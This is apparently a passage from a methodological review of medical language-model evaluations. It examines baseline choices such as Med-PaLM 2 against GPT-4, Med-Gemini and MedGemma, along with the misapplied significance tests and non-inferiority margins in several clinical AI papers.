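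More recent evidence is limited. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, a review from July 2026, covers eight studies. None printed its prompts in full, and only one referred to a reporting guideline for language models, TRIPOD-LLM. Two chatbot studies from the following two months included completed CHART forms. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* tested five chatbots on vegetarian and vegan nutrition and reports how it set its sample size. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* asked five chatbots 60 questions about diabetic nerve pain and compared them in pairs on the same questions. Both research teams may have planned to do this regardless of CHART, and two studies are too few to show how common the practice has become.

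## Which baselines developers choose for their own models

The meaning of a claimed lead depends on which models the paper compares. Jeong and colleagues reviewed the nine papers that introduced the medical models in their study, seven on language models and two on models that also read images. The six papers on Med42-v1, Med42-v2, BioMistral, Meditron, LLaVA-Med and Med-Flamingo compared the new model with its base model. The three on OpenBioLLM, Clinical-Camel and BioMedGPT-LM did not. The BioMistral and Meditron teams partly accounted for the effect of the prompt, which can mean varying the worked examples but not the format. None of the nine teams tested whether its gain was statistically significant.

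These nine papers cover open models that Jeong and colleagues wanted to test, so six out of nine is not an estimate for the whole field. A paper that compares its model with the base model can also include less evenly matched comparisons. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the study, objects that Meditron's developers fine-tuned (further trained) Meditron-70B on MedQA's practice questions and compared it with Med42-v1-70B without doing the same for that model. This example is uncertain, because the longer version of the study lists MedQA among the texts in Med42's own medical training and criticises a different comparison instead.

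Developers choose from several kinds of baseline, and one comparison can belong to more than one kind.

| Baseline | What a lead over it can show | What else may explain the lead |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own base model | medical training helped | a better prompt or more computation for the new model |
| An older or smaller medical model | progress since that model | a newer or larger base model |
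| A leading general model with a simple prompt | the new system beats what a casual user would get | better prompting |
| A copied score | a rough ranking | different prompts, marking or questions |
| A model with no training on the test's practice questions | practice on such questions helps | familiarity with the style of one exam |
| A model that answers once, against one that answers many times | the model and the extra computation together do better | the extra computation alone |
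| A version that already has a successor | the new model led at one point in time | the age of the rival |

### Med-PaLM 2 against GPT-4

*Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Med-PaLM 2, which Google made by fine-tuning its general model PaLM 2 on medical questions, including 10,178 practice questions from MedQA. The paper reports a top MedQA score of 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2, compared with 81.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 86.1% for GPT-4-base, a version OpenAI did not offer to the public.

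Google copied both rivals' scores from a paper by a mainly Microsoft team instead of running the models itself. That team had put five worked examples before each question and taken one answer. It had deliberately chosen a basic prompt to show what GPT-4 could do without special effort. Google's own 86.5% was the best result from several methods. The table shows the scores from this comparison and the two that followed.

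| System | Who ran it | Method | MedQA, % right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Med-PaLM 2 | Google | five examples, one answer | 79.7 |
| GPT-4 | Microsoft | five examples, one answer | 81.4 |
| Med-PaLM 2 | Google | vote among 11 reasoned answers | 83.7 |
| Med-PaLM 2 | Google | ensemble refinement, 44 answers | 85.4 |
| GPT-4-base | Microsoft | five examples, one answer | 86.1 |
| Med-PaLM 2, tuned only on MedQA | Google | best method | 86.5 |
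| GPT-4 | Microsoft | Medprompt, vote among 5 answers | 90.2 |
| GPT-4 | Microsoft | larger Medprompt, vote among 11 answers | 90.6 |
| Med-Gemini | Google | several answers and up to four rounds of web search | 91.1 |

When given five examples in the prompt and allowed one answer per question, Med-PaLM 2 scored lower than both versions of GPT-4. Its lead came from ensemble refinement, in which the model writes 11 reasoned answers, reads them all, writes 33 revised answers and gives the most frequent one. Even with this method, the standard version of Med-PaLM 2 answered about nine fewer questions correctly than GPT-4-base. The version that scored 86.5% answered five more correctly than GPT-4-base, but Google had tuned it on MedQA alone. Singhal and colleagues report all these figures, but they put the five-example score in a separate table from GPT-4's scores.

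The paper reports a gain of more than 19 points over Med-PaLM, Google's previous medical model, and credits it to the combination of a better base model, medical fine-tuning and new prompting. Neither table has a row for PaLM 2 itself, so a reader cannot tell from the scores how much the medical fine-tuning contributed.

Later that year Microsoft showed how much better GPT-4 could perform than it had with the company's own simple prompt. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called Medprompt. For each test question, a program finds the five most similar practice questions and shows them to GPT-4, together with explanations that GPT-4 wrote in advance. The researchers kept an explanation only if it led to the right answer. GPT-4 then answers the test question five times, with the options in a different order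 each time, and the most frequent answer becomes the final one.

Medprompt raised GPT-4's score from 81.4% to 90.2%, a gain of 112 questions, without changing the model. That gain is larger than the difference between Med-PaLM 2's weakest and strongest results. When the researchers added Medprompt's parts one at a time, written reasoning gave the largest gain, 3.4 points, while the choice of examples and the vote over shuffled options gave 2.2 points each. They caution that adding the parts in a different order would change these gains.

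In one of their side experiments, GPT-4 scored 83.8% with worked explanations that Google's clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2's prompt, and 86.9% with explanations it had written itself. Both prompts used five fixed examples, and GPT-4 gave one answer per question. A developer who gives every model the same prompt may therefore still favour the model it was written for.

Microsoft's comparison also has gaps. Nori and colleagues copied Med-PaLM 2's scores from Google, but they took the best published result on each test, so the comparison was not obviously unfair to Med-PaLM 2. GPT-4 also used fewer answers per question, 5 against 44. But nobody tried Medprompt on Med-PaLM 2 or PaLM 2. The result shows that a well-prompted general model beat the best published score of a medical one, which is a good reason to doubt that medical training is necessary. Showing that medical training adds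 nothing would require testing the same base model with and without it. GPT-4 was also given some of the exam's practice questions, since Medprompt puts five of them before every test question.

Researchers who keep adjusting a prompt risk fitting it to the test questions. Nori and colleagues set aside a random fifth of each test and did not look at it until the end. GPT-4 averaged 91.3% on the unseen parts and 90.6% on the rest, so the prompt had probably not been fitted to particular questions.

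### Twelve questions between Med-Gemini and GPT-4

Google regained the record with its next medical model, Med-Gemini, which scored 91.1% on MedQA according to *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (Saab, Tu and colleagues, 2024). Med-Gemini is a version of Gemini 1.0 Ultra trained to use web search. It writes several reasoned answers to each question. If the answers differ too much, it writes three search queries, reads the results and tries again, for up to four rounds.

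The abstract compares the score of 91.1% with Med-PaLM 2's and reports a lead of 4.6 points. The results table includes a higher baseline, GPT-4 with Medprompt at 90.2%, a figure Google took from Nori and colleagues. On 1,273 questions, the lead over that baseline is 12 right answers (1,160 against 1,148).

Neither paper shows which questions both systems got right, so readers can't calculate the p-value from the published scores. The scores do limit the possible p-values. Med-Gemini missed 113 questions and GPT-4 missed 125, so the number of discordant questions, those that only one system got right, must be between 12 and 238.

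| Discordant questions | Share of the test | p-value (plain McNemar's test) |
|---|---|---|
| 12, the minimum | 0.9% | 0.0005 |
| 36 | 2.8% | 0.046 |
| 64 | 5.0% | 0.13 |
| 128 | 10.1% | 0.29 |
| 238, the maximum | 18.7% | 0.44 |

Med-Gemini's lead over GPT-4 is significant at the 0.05 level only if there were at most 36 questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. In that case, GPT-4 must have missed at least 101 of the 113 questions that Med-Gemini missed. That much overlap is unlikely for two models from different companies, one of which used web search.

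Faulty questions could make the models' failures more alike, since no model can reliably answer a question with a missing figure or a wrong answer key. Saab and colleagues had at least three US physicians check every question, and judged 7.4% unfit because of missing information, a wrong answer in the key or more than one defensible answer. Med-Gemini did worse on these, but dropping them raised its score only to 91.8%, so roughly 97 of its 113 errors were on questions the physicians considered sound.

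The choice of which GPT-4 score to copy also mattered. Nori and colleagues had published 90.6% for the larger version of Medprompt, with 20 examples and 11 answers per question. Med-Gemini beats that score by seven questions, a lead that would be significant only if the two systems differed on 11 questions or fewer.

Web search also complicates the comparison. Med-Gemini's score rose from 87.2% to 91.1% over the rounds of search, so without them it would have been three points behind GPT-4 with Medprompt, which had no web access. Google's table therefore compares two models using different aids. It is reasonable evidence that, with those aids, the models were about equally good at this exam in 2024, but it reveals little about which company had the better medical model.

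For some tests with images, Google itself ran GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that reads images. It used OpenAI's public service and the same prompt as for Med-Gemini, which removes one source of doubt about the comparison. On one of these tests, a set of 46 sample questions from the US medical licensing exam, Med-Gemini scored 93.5% and GPT-4V 80.4%, a difference of six questions. With so few questions, the lead is significant by the exact McNemar's test only if GPT-4V got nothing right that Med-Gemini got wrong.

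### How copied scores spread

A score copied from another paper can be credited to the wrong model. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering* reports 86.1% on MedQA for GPT-4-base. *Gemini Goes to Med School* (2024), by Ankit Pal and Malaikannan Sankarasubbu, who also developed OpenBioLLM, attributes that score to "5-shot GPT-4". The publicly available GPT-4 had scored 81.4% with a 5-shot prompt, or about 60 fewer correct answers. The error makes Google's Gemini Pro, which scored 67.0%, look 19 points worse than GPT-4 instead of 14. It gave OpenBioLLM no advantage and looks like a simple mistake.

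Google copied OpenBioLLM's own score, 78.2% on MedQA for the 70B version, into its 2025 report on MedGemma and again into the journal version, *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Medicine* in October. The journal version uses the score to support its statement that MedGemma's 86.2% was "substantially higher than the next closest well-documented open model", apart from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The lead is 8.0 points. Medprompt raised GPT-4's score by 8.8 points, so a lead of that size over a score obtained with someone else's prompt could come largely from the difference in prompts.

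Clinicians also use reported scores to choose which models to study. *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model* tested OpenBioLLM-70B on real questions from radiation oncologists, choosing it because it was one of the best open models on medical question-answering tests. This is a sensible way to pick a model when nothing better is available, but the choice then depends on how the original scores were obtained.

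According to the *MedGemma Technical Report*, Google copied results only for rivals that had a public description, a named person or institution responsible for them, clear licence terms and at least one technical report. This was partly to avoid models that might have been trained on the test questions. The conditions cover only documentation, so a developer can meet all four and still use a weak prompt or a lenient marking program. They can also exclude a strong model with poor documentation, which is why the words "well-documented" in the *Nature Medicine* article matter.

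### Baselines of models from 2025 and 2026

Google compared MedGemma with a broad set of models, including leading general models of mid-2025 such as o3 and Gemini 2.5, which it ran itself. It also looked for a prompt that suited the general models, and told them in an opening message that they were helpful medical assistants because this could improve their answers.

Even so, one rival, GPT-4o, gained enough to overtake MedGemma 27B. MedGemma 27B was about 15 MedQA questions ahead in the 2025 report. In the *Nature Medicine* article, it has 86.2% to GPT-4o's 91.0%, about 61 questions behind, mostly because GPT-4o gained about 57 questions. A 61-question gap has a p-value below 0.001 by McNemar's test, even if the errors overlap in the least favourable way. Neither table gives a version date for GPT-4o, so Google may have tested a different version, and a new prompt or marking program could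 also have changed the score.

MedGemma's lead over Gemma 3 shrank less, from 12.8 points in the report to 11.3 in the article. That comparison matters most for the developers' main claim that medical training improved the model.

The article appeared fifteen months after MedGemma's release in July 2025, and by then the models MedGemma was compared with were old. In April 2026, half a year before the article, Google had published a MedQA score of 95.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, higher than any in the article's table. Sellergren and colleagues word their claim accordingly, calling MedGemma the best open model of its kind "at the time of its release". A reader who misses that qualification will think the claim still held when the article appeared.

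The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*, where Google published that score, omits the base model, Gemma 3, from its table of results on MedQA and the other established tests. That table compares the new model with two earlier MedGemma models, Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 4B and Gemini 3. Gemma 3 4B appears only in a second table, for the new tasks. To find the gain over the base model on MedQA, a reader must take Gemma 3's score from an older publication, and Google has published two figures for it, 50.7% and 52.4%.

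Google's researchers adjusted the prompts for MedGemma 1.5 by hand on practice questions and set its temperature to zero after informal trials. They left the other companies' models at their default settings. These choices favour MedGemma 1.5, yet Qwen3 VL 4B beat it on MedQA by 7.7 points, which is stronger evidence for Qwen3 VL 4B than the same lead would be in an even comparison.

On the new tasks, MedGemma 1.5 was presumably the only model trained on data from the same source as the test. Google trained it on 167,674 examples from a private collection of MRI scans and tested it on other scans from that collection. It identified conditions correctly 64.7% of the time, against 51.1% for Gemma 3 4B and 55.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. On a private set of pathology slides, MedGemma 1.5 scored 49.4 and Gemini 3 Pro 12.2. That score measures how closely a description matches the wording of the original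 report, so it favours a model trained on reports by the same pathologists. Both results are encouraging for a clinic with similar scans and reports, but they are weaker evidence of how MedGemma 1.5 would perform at other hospitals, or of how well Gemini would do after the same training.

The Chinese company Baichuan tests its medical models mainly against leading general-purpose ones. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) reports outperforming o3, Grok 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on HealthBench. Five months later, *Baichuan-M3* (2026) used a newer baseline, GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting, and reported HealthBench scores of 65.1 for Baichuan-M3 and 63.3 for GPT-5.2. On HealthBench Hard, a selection of 1,000 difficult conversations, the scores were 44.4 for Baichuan-M3, 42.0 for GPT-5.2 and 39.6 for AntAngelMed, another medical model.

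Baichuan compares its model with strong rivals, but grading is a more likely problem than chance for its 1.8-point lead. If the differences between paired replies have a standard deviation of 30 points, that lead over 5,000 conversations is about four standard errors. However, an automatic grader gave these scores, and in EPFL's tests the choice of grader changed a score by more than five times Baichuan's lead. The lead is therefore meaningful only if the same grader scored both models' replies under the same instructions.

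A lead over GPT-5.2 also does not show where Baichuan-M3's ability comes from. Baichuan adds a detailed comparison with its previous model, M2, and finds gains on most kinds of task. Like Google's comparison of Med-PaLM 2 with Med-PaLM, this measures progress between releases and does not isolate any one cause.

### Physicians as a baseline

Some developers compare a model with people, and the conditions those people work under then matter as much as the prompt does for a model. Microsoft's MAI-DxO directs a language model through a diagnosis. It starts with a short description of a patient, asks questions, orders tests and names a disease. Microsoft gave physicians the same task with difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

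In the first version of the study, the 2025 preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, the physicians were generalists and had to work without search engines or other reference materials. They diagnosed 20% of cases correctly on average, compared with 80% for MAI-DxO, or 85.5% in its most accurate and most expensive setting. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which the physicians had reference materials. MAI-DxO scored 83% and the physicians 36%, according to Microsoft AI (2026) in *Building Medical Superintelligence*.

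| Study | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, no reference materials | 80 to 85.5% | 20% | 60 to 65.5 points |
| 2026, with reference materials, very hard cases | 83% | 36% | 47 points |
| 2026, more typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 33 points |

On the hard cases the gap shrank by at least 13 points, and nearly all of the change was in the physicians' results. The two studies are not a controlled experiment, so reference materials may not explain the whole difference, but the change is in the expected direction. Doctors who can't use reference books have to rely on memory, even though a patient's outcome depends on what the doctor can find out.

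The 2026 gap is still large, and it is much better evidence that MAI-DxO can outperform a generalist on such cases. It is weaker evidence about how the two would compare in a hospital, where a generalist would usually call a specialist about a baffling patient. The gap was also smaller on the emergency cases, which are closer to ordinary work. A developer who wants to show a large lead over doctors will find it on rare diseases, because generalists have the least experience with them and a language model's training text helps most there.

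### Developers' reasons for their choices

The most straightforward reason for developers to leave out a rival model or copy its published score is that they cannot run the model themselves. *Exploring Capabilities of Large Language Models such as ChatGPT in Radiation Oncology* left out Med-PaLM because the public could not use it. Microsoft had the same reason to copy Med-PaLM 2's scores in 2023. This reason does not apply to a model that anyone can pay to use, as Google could with GPT-4.

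Privacy concerns can prevent developers from using even a publicly available model as a baseline. Google did not send hospital X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection to OpenAI's o3, citing privacy. Technical limits can also rule out a model. Saab and colleagues tried to test GPT-4 on long patient records, but the records were too long for it to process. These reasons apply to those tests but not to MedQA, whose questions are public and short.

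Cost can limit how thoroughly a team tests rival models. Ensemble refinement on all of MedQA requires 56,012 generated answers, and Medprompt requires 6,365, so a small laboratory may be unable to test every rival this way. It can usually still run each rival once and compare those results with its own model's score from one answer per question. Singhal and colleagues reported such a score for Med-PaLM 2, 79.7%.

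Cost can also justify comparing a small model only with other small models. Sellergren and colleagues estimate that the most expensive model in their comparison cost 500 times as much to run as MedGemma 4B. They recommend models like MedGemma to users who need low costs, a version that never changes, full control over further training or a system that runs offline. They concede that other users may be better off with a leading general model. Jeong and colleagues mention patient privacy as another reason to use open medical models. o3 is not a realistic option for a clinic with such needs, so comparing a small model with it does little to help the clinic choose.

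A clinic that could install a small medical model could also install a small general one, so the baselines should include the best small general models as well as older medical models. Which model scores higher then depends on the task. Qwen3 VL 4B beats MedGemma 1.5 4B on MedQA, while MedGemma 1.5 leads by 76.8% to 41.9% at grading diabetic eye disease from photographs and by 2.3 points at answering questions about patient records. Google had trained MedGemma 1.5 on material from the collections used in both of the tests where it leads.

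New models come out so quickly that a first publication can fairly omit the latest ones. Google announced Med-PaLM 2 on 14 March 2023, six days before Microsoft published GPT-4's scores and a month before those for GPT-4-base. Singhal and colleagues added both sets of scores to their paper in May, so an update is possible at short notice. Omitting newer models is harder to excuse in a journal article that appears more than a year after the model it describes. Google changed several of the general models' scores between its 2025 report and the *Nature Medicine* article, but the table of exam scores still has no general model newer than mid-2025. Peer review makes some delay unavoidable, and stating the date a claim applies to is the honest way to handle it, though adding a column for a current model would help readers more.

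A developer can also defend leaving out the base model by arguing that users care about the best system available, not its components. That holds for a hospital choosing a product, including packages for doctors such as OpenEvidence. But the argument obliges the developer to compare the new system with the best available rival, using search and repeated answers for the rival if the new system has them. A general model given a simple prompt and allowed one answer does not meet that standard, nor does last year's version.

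The argument fails when the paper's contribution is a training method or a collection of medical texts. Such a paper needs to include the base model in its table, with a prompt chosen as carefully as the adapted model's. The base model is also the easiest baseline to include, since the developers already have it on their own computers.

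## Which significance tests individual papers report

Authors usually describe their significance tests in a paragraph or two at the end of the methods section. From that description and the published scores, a reader can often work out what the authors counted as one observation, and sometimes recalculate the p-value. Reading a few papers this closely can show how a test goes wrong, but it can't establish how often that happens.

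### Margins that grow as the test set shrinks

Liu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models*, trained Meta's small general model Llama 3.1 8B to turn hospital reports into database entries, such as the type and side of a cancer. They compared it with a medical student on four sets of reports, using another annotator's labels as the answer key and counting a report as correct only if every entry matched.

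The abstract describes the model as "non-inferior" to the student on all four sets. A non-inferiority test starts from the null hypothesis that the model is worse by at least a certain margin. Rejecting that hypothesis shows that any shortfall is smaller than the margin. The margin should therefore be the largest loss of accuracy that users could accept, and researchers should choose it before they see the data. Liu and colleagues instead calculated the smallest shortfall that each test set could rule out with 80% power. Their description corresponds to this formula:

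$$\text{margin} = (1.645 + 0.84) \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the student's right-or-wrong scores and *n* is the number of reports. The constants stand for a one-sided 5% threshold and 80% power.

| Reports | Number | Student, % right | Model, % right | Published margin, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone marrow | 218 | 85.8 | 89.4 | 5.9 |
| Breast | 294 | 75.5 | 91.5 | 6.3 |
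| Prostate | 130 | 83.1 | 91.5 | 8.2 |
| Kidney | 72 | 83.3 | 87.5 | 13.5 |

The formula reproduces three of the margins. For the kidney reports it gives about 11 points, and the paper does not explain the difference.

With a margin of this kind, a model as good as the student has an 80% chance of passing, no matter how few reports there are. Having fewer reports makes it easier for a worse model to pass. If the model were truly 5.9 points worse than the student, it would pass about 5% of the time on the bone marrow reports and about 40% of the time on the kidney reports. With only ten kidney reports, the formula would allow a shortfall of about 29 points.

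The model scored higher than the student on every set, so the non-inferiority margin matters mainly for the smallest set, the kidney reports. With a fixed margin of 5 points, an unpaired test on the published accuracies gives a p-value of about 0.06 for the kidney reports and below 0.01 for the other sets. The margin matters more for GPT-4, which scored 80.6% on the kidney reports and failed the non-inferiority test with a p-value of 0.09. An unpaired test with the 13.5-point margin gives a p-value of about 0.05, so whether GPT-4 passes depends on details the paper doesn't report, such as whether the t-test was paired.

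The answer key also favours the trained model, because its training labels came from the same source and it could learn the first annotator's habits, which the student had no chance to do. Liu and colleagues reviewed the disagreements between the two annotators and attributed 39.4% of them to ambiguous reports. Training on those labels does not fully explain the student's lower scores, since GPT-4 had no such training and still outscored the student on three of the four sets.

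According to the abstract, the model also needs no more than 100 training reports to reach human level. The non-inferiority tests do not directly support this claim, because they used models trained on up to 391 reports. The evidence for it is a graph in which models trained on fewer reports reach the student's accuracy, but this comparison was not tested for significance.

Liu and colleagues also drew 5,000 bootstrap samples, but only to calculate confidence intervals. They tested non-inferiority with a t-test, and using a different method for each is not a problem here.

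### Five runs on the same cases

*Evaluating acute image ordering for real-world patient cases via language model alignment* (Yao, Chae and colleagues, 2025) examines how well language models choose scans for emergency patients. Asking a model directly for a scan worked badly. The researchers instead had it pick one of 224 topics in the American College of Radiology's guidelines, and a program looked up the recommended scan. They tested this method on 1,599 one-sentence case descriptions in five groups, the smallest with 145 cases.

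Yao and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds and compared the two sets of five scores with an unpaired t-test, so each run is one observation. The p-values for the guideline method go down to about 10⁻¹⁵, where the lead is more than 150 times its standard error. They are this small mostly because the t-test divides the lead by the variation between runs, and the answers varied little. Yao and colleagues had set the models' temperature to 0 to minimise that variation.

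Running five seeds on the same cases can show that the ranking would probably hold in another run, but not how it might change with other patients. The main result would still be significant under a better test, because the guideline method led by at least 42%. If that figure is in percentage points, the lead is about seven standard errors even in an unpaired test on the smallest group.

The evidence for smaller gains is weaker. Putting solved cases in the prompt improved Llama 3's choice of topic by up to 9%, with a p-value of 0.014 on one group. Yao and colleagues tried eight ways of finding suitable cases and reported the best one for each model and group, but the p-value is not adjusted for that selection. They also used one-tailed tests for improvements to a model and two-tailed tests for comparisons between models, although doubling the one-tailed p-values would not raise any of the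 significant ones above 0.05.

For the comparison with clinicians, the test changes to McNemar's and the unit to the patient. There is an obvious reason for the change, since the clinicians had treated each of the 117 patients only once. But the p-values do not fit the published accuracies:

| | Accuracy | p-value against clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 39.3% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.0% | 0.044 |
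| Llama 3 | 61.5% | 0.099 |

Llama 3 has the larger lead but also the larger p-value. If each patient's scans were scored as either right or wrong, its lead of 26 patients could not give a p-value above about 0.02 in McNemar's test, however the errors overlapped. But the study measures accuracy as the share of the chosen scans that the guidelines consider appropriate, which can be a fraction. McNemar's test needs a right-or-wrong outcome, so it must have used some other measure, which the methods section does not define.

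The abstract cautiously describes the models' accuracy as "comparable to clinicians". The results section goes further and calls the models non-inferior at avoiding unnecessary and missed scans because McNemar's test found no significant difference, but it gives no non-inferiority margin. Claude missed a needed scan in about four cases and the clinicians in about seven, so the test had little power to detect a difference in missed scans.

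The paper's best-supported claim is that the model can help people choose scans. In a preregistered experiment, 30 "clinicians" (23 medical students and 7 resident physicians) each handled 50 cases, with the model's advice on a random half. Yao and colleagues clustered the standard errors by participant and by case to allow for differences between people and between cases. Advice raised accuracy by 8.1 points, with a 95% interval from 2.2 to 14.0.

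### Shared questions treated as separate samples

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) compared the accuracies of 12 models using chi-square tests with a Bonferroni correction. Each model answered the same 655 exam questions from five specialties, plus two GPT-4 rephrasings of each, for a total of 1,965 questions.

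A chi-square test of this kind ignores the pairing, which usually makes the p-values too large. Counting three wordings of a question as three independent questions makes the p-values too small. The overall scores of GPT-4o (73.8%) and GPT-4 (66.0%) can show the size of both effects, although Omar and colleagues ran their tests within each specialty. The last two rows of the table assume that rewording never changes whether an answer is right, and the last row also assumes that the models disagree on 20% of the questions.

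| Calculation | Standard error of the gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, 1,965 questions | 1.5 points | below 0.000001 |
| Unpaired, 655 questions | 2.5 points | 0.002 |
| Paired, 655 questions | 1.7 points | 0.00001 |

Twelve models form 66 pairs, so a Bonferroni correction for all of them requires a p-value below about 0.0008. Correcting only the number of questions would make this lead non-significant, but correcting the pairing as well would make it significant again. The two mistakes partly cancel out in this example, but they may not for other pairs of models.

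The abstract's main claim is that worse models gave their answers higher confidence ratings, with a correlation of −0.40 and a p-value of 0.001. The 12 pairs of averages in the paper's table give a correlation of −0.43 and a p-value of about 0.17. A p-value near 0.001 would fit 60 observations, one for each model in each specialty. But a model that is very confident about surgery is probably also confident about paediatrics, so its five results are far from independent. Several of the models also come from the same developers, so the effective sample is 12 at most, and the data do not establish the pattern.

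The unit of analysis is also unclear in a paper that found GPT-4o was 5.4 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. The paper gives a p-value of 0.003 in the abstract and 0.006 in a table. With the published standard deviations, a t-test on all 1,965 answers would give a far smaller p-value, so these tests probably compared a few averages.

### A probable test on bootstrap replicates

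In *Large language model-based triage to identify antiretroviral therapy adherence barriers*, Ma, Achiche and colleagues (2026) trained models to read messages from people with HIV and detect what keeps them from taking their medicine, such as side effects or money problems. They trained general models (BERT and Google's Flan-T5) and versions of them that other teams had adapted to medical text. They scored each model by Macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores across all categories.

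Ma and colleagues report in their abstract that the general models significantly outperformed the medical ones (*P* < .001). They drew 300 bootstrap samples to estimate each model's average Macro-F1 and its interval, and compared the "Macro-F1 means" with the Mann-Whitney U test, an unpaired test based on ranks. This test needs many scores per model, but a model has only one Macro-F1 on a test set. They do not state which scores they used, but the 300 bootstrap replicates are the obvious candidates.

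On 1,000 sentences from outside sources, the medical model BioBERT scored 0.65 (interval 0.62 to 0.68) and BERT scored 0.64 (interval 0.61 to 0.67). The paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for this difference. An unpaired calculation from the intervals gives about 0.6, and pairing could bring that below 0.001 only if the two models made almost exactly the same mistakes. A Mann-Whitney test on 300 replicates per model would easily produce such a p-value, because enough replicates make almost any difference significant, as simulations show.

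Some of the claims are still sound. The table shows three of the gaps, recalculated from the published intervals without pairing. The paper reports the same *P* < .001 for all three.

| Comparison | Macro-F1 | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large and its medical version, test set | 0.83 and 0.72 | 4.7 |
| BERT and BioClinicalBERT, test set | 0.85 and 0.83 | 1.1 |
| Flan-T5-xl and GPT-4.1, outside sentences | 0.71 and 0.62 | 4.2 |

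The data support the claim for the large Flan-T5 model and the lead over GPT-4.1, but they do not clearly support the claim for BERT. A paired bootstrap on the same predictions would resolve this with little extra work.

The sentences are not independent either. About 45% of the original data (6,185 of 13,780 sentences) came from only 27 interviews, and Ma and colleagues split the data randomly by sentence, so a model could be trained on some of a person's sentences and tested on others. This may be one reason Flan-T5-xl's score fell from 0.83 on the test set to 0.71 on the outside sentences.

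### Claims to beat both general and medical models

Abstracts seldom include enough detail to judge a broad claim of superiority. *A generalist medical language model for disease diagnosis assistance* (2025) introduced MedFound, a 176-billion-parameter model trained on medical texts and patient records. Its abstract states that MedFound outperformed other language models and specialised models on common and rare diseases, but gives no scores, sample sizes or significance tests.

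Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim in *DxDirector* for a model of only 7 billion parameters that directs a diagnosis step by step. They compared it with general models such as GPT-4o and medical models such as OpenBioLLM-70B on four public collections of 344 to 22,901 cases. The abstract uses "superior" for results on both the largest and smallest collections. If two models disagree on 15% of cases, a 1-point lead is about four standard errors on the largest but only half a standard error on the smallest.

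Xu and colleagues also had specialists judge the model's diagnoses of 160 hospital patients in nine departments. They report that in many departments the model could stand in for a specialist in 60 to 75% of cases. The departments averaged about 18 patients each, and a result of 12 out of 18 would have a 95% confidence interval of 44 to 84%.

*Medical knowledge representation enhancement in large language models through clinical tokens optimization* uses a paired, one-tailed Wilcoxon test to compare Medical-LLaMA, a Chinese medical model, with the general model Chinese-LLaMA2. The test gave a p-value of 0.014 on scores assigned by another language model, DeepSeek-R1. A two-tailed test would give about 0.027, which is still significant. The published test statistic is consistent with only about 26 non-zero differences between the models' scores. Scores from another language model are a weak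 outcome measure, and pairing does not correct for that. The result shows that DeepSeek-R1 gave higher scores to Medical-LLaMA's answers on a small sample, which is a weaker finding than the paper's conclusion that Medical-LLaMA understands medical knowledge more precisely.

*Relation-aware dynamic knowledge subgraph enhanced large language models* has the clearest statistics among these developers' papers, though the lead it reports is small. Its method adds a network of medical facts to a general model. With Llama 3 8B, the method scored 61.04% on the MedMCQA exam questions, against 60.12% for the closest rival. The paper reports the spread of each score and a paired bootstrap on the test questions, with 10,000 resamples and Holm's correction. Reporting both is useful because they measure different things.

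### Different tests for different outcomes

Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) had good reasons to use more than one significance test in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*. They introduced AMIE, a version of Google's PaLM 2 trained to interview patients. Actors played 159 patients, and each patient had one text chat with AMIE and one with a primary care physician. Three specialists then judged both consultations, and the actors rated them too.

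Tu and colleagues used a bootstrap test for diagnostic accuracy, where a diagnosis is either on the list or missing from it, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for the ratings, most of which use a five-point scale. Before testing, they combined the three specialists' assessments by majority vote or median, so each patient counts once in both tests. They used two-sided tests and corrected the p-values for the number of comparisons.

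A different test would hardly have mattered. McNemar's test would have suited the diagnoses equally well. Some ratings were yes-or-no answers, for which the large-sample Wilcoxon test gives the same result as the plain McNemar's test.

The tests support the abstract's claims that AMIE diagnosed more accurately and was rated better on 30 of 32 scales by specialists and 25 of 26 by the actors. The main weakness is that only 20 physicians took part, with about eight patients each. The p-value for naming the right diagnosis first is 0.0017. If results from the same physician had a correlation of 0.1, it would rise to about 0.016, which is still significant. The paper also calls AMIE "non-inferior" on the remaining scales without stating a margin. One of those scales measures whether the consultation was free of made-up information, where a small shortfall could matter to patients.

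*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) also matches its significance tests to the outcomes. Its system, MIRA, orders medical tests and makes diagnoses in a simulated hospital record system. On 311 emergency cases, MIRA was right 87.8% of the time and four board-certified physicians were right 78.1% of the time. The exact McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.000287, which is precise enough to work out how many cases only one side got right. MIRA's lead is 30 cases, and the p-value fits only if MIRA alone was right on 48 and the physicians alone on 18. To compare how many needed medical tests each side failed to order, the paper uses the Wilcoxon test, which suits counts.

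The analysis of single diagnoses is less convincing. MIRA's largest lead was in pancreatitis, where it got 40 of 42 cases right and the physicians got 33. The text reports *P* < 0.05 for this difference. With these counts, the smallest p-value an exact McNemar's test can give is 0.016, and Holm's method compares the smallest of eight p-values with 0.006. The result could be significant after correction only if at least five of the other seven diagnoses had smaller p-values, so the reported p-value appears to be uncorrected.

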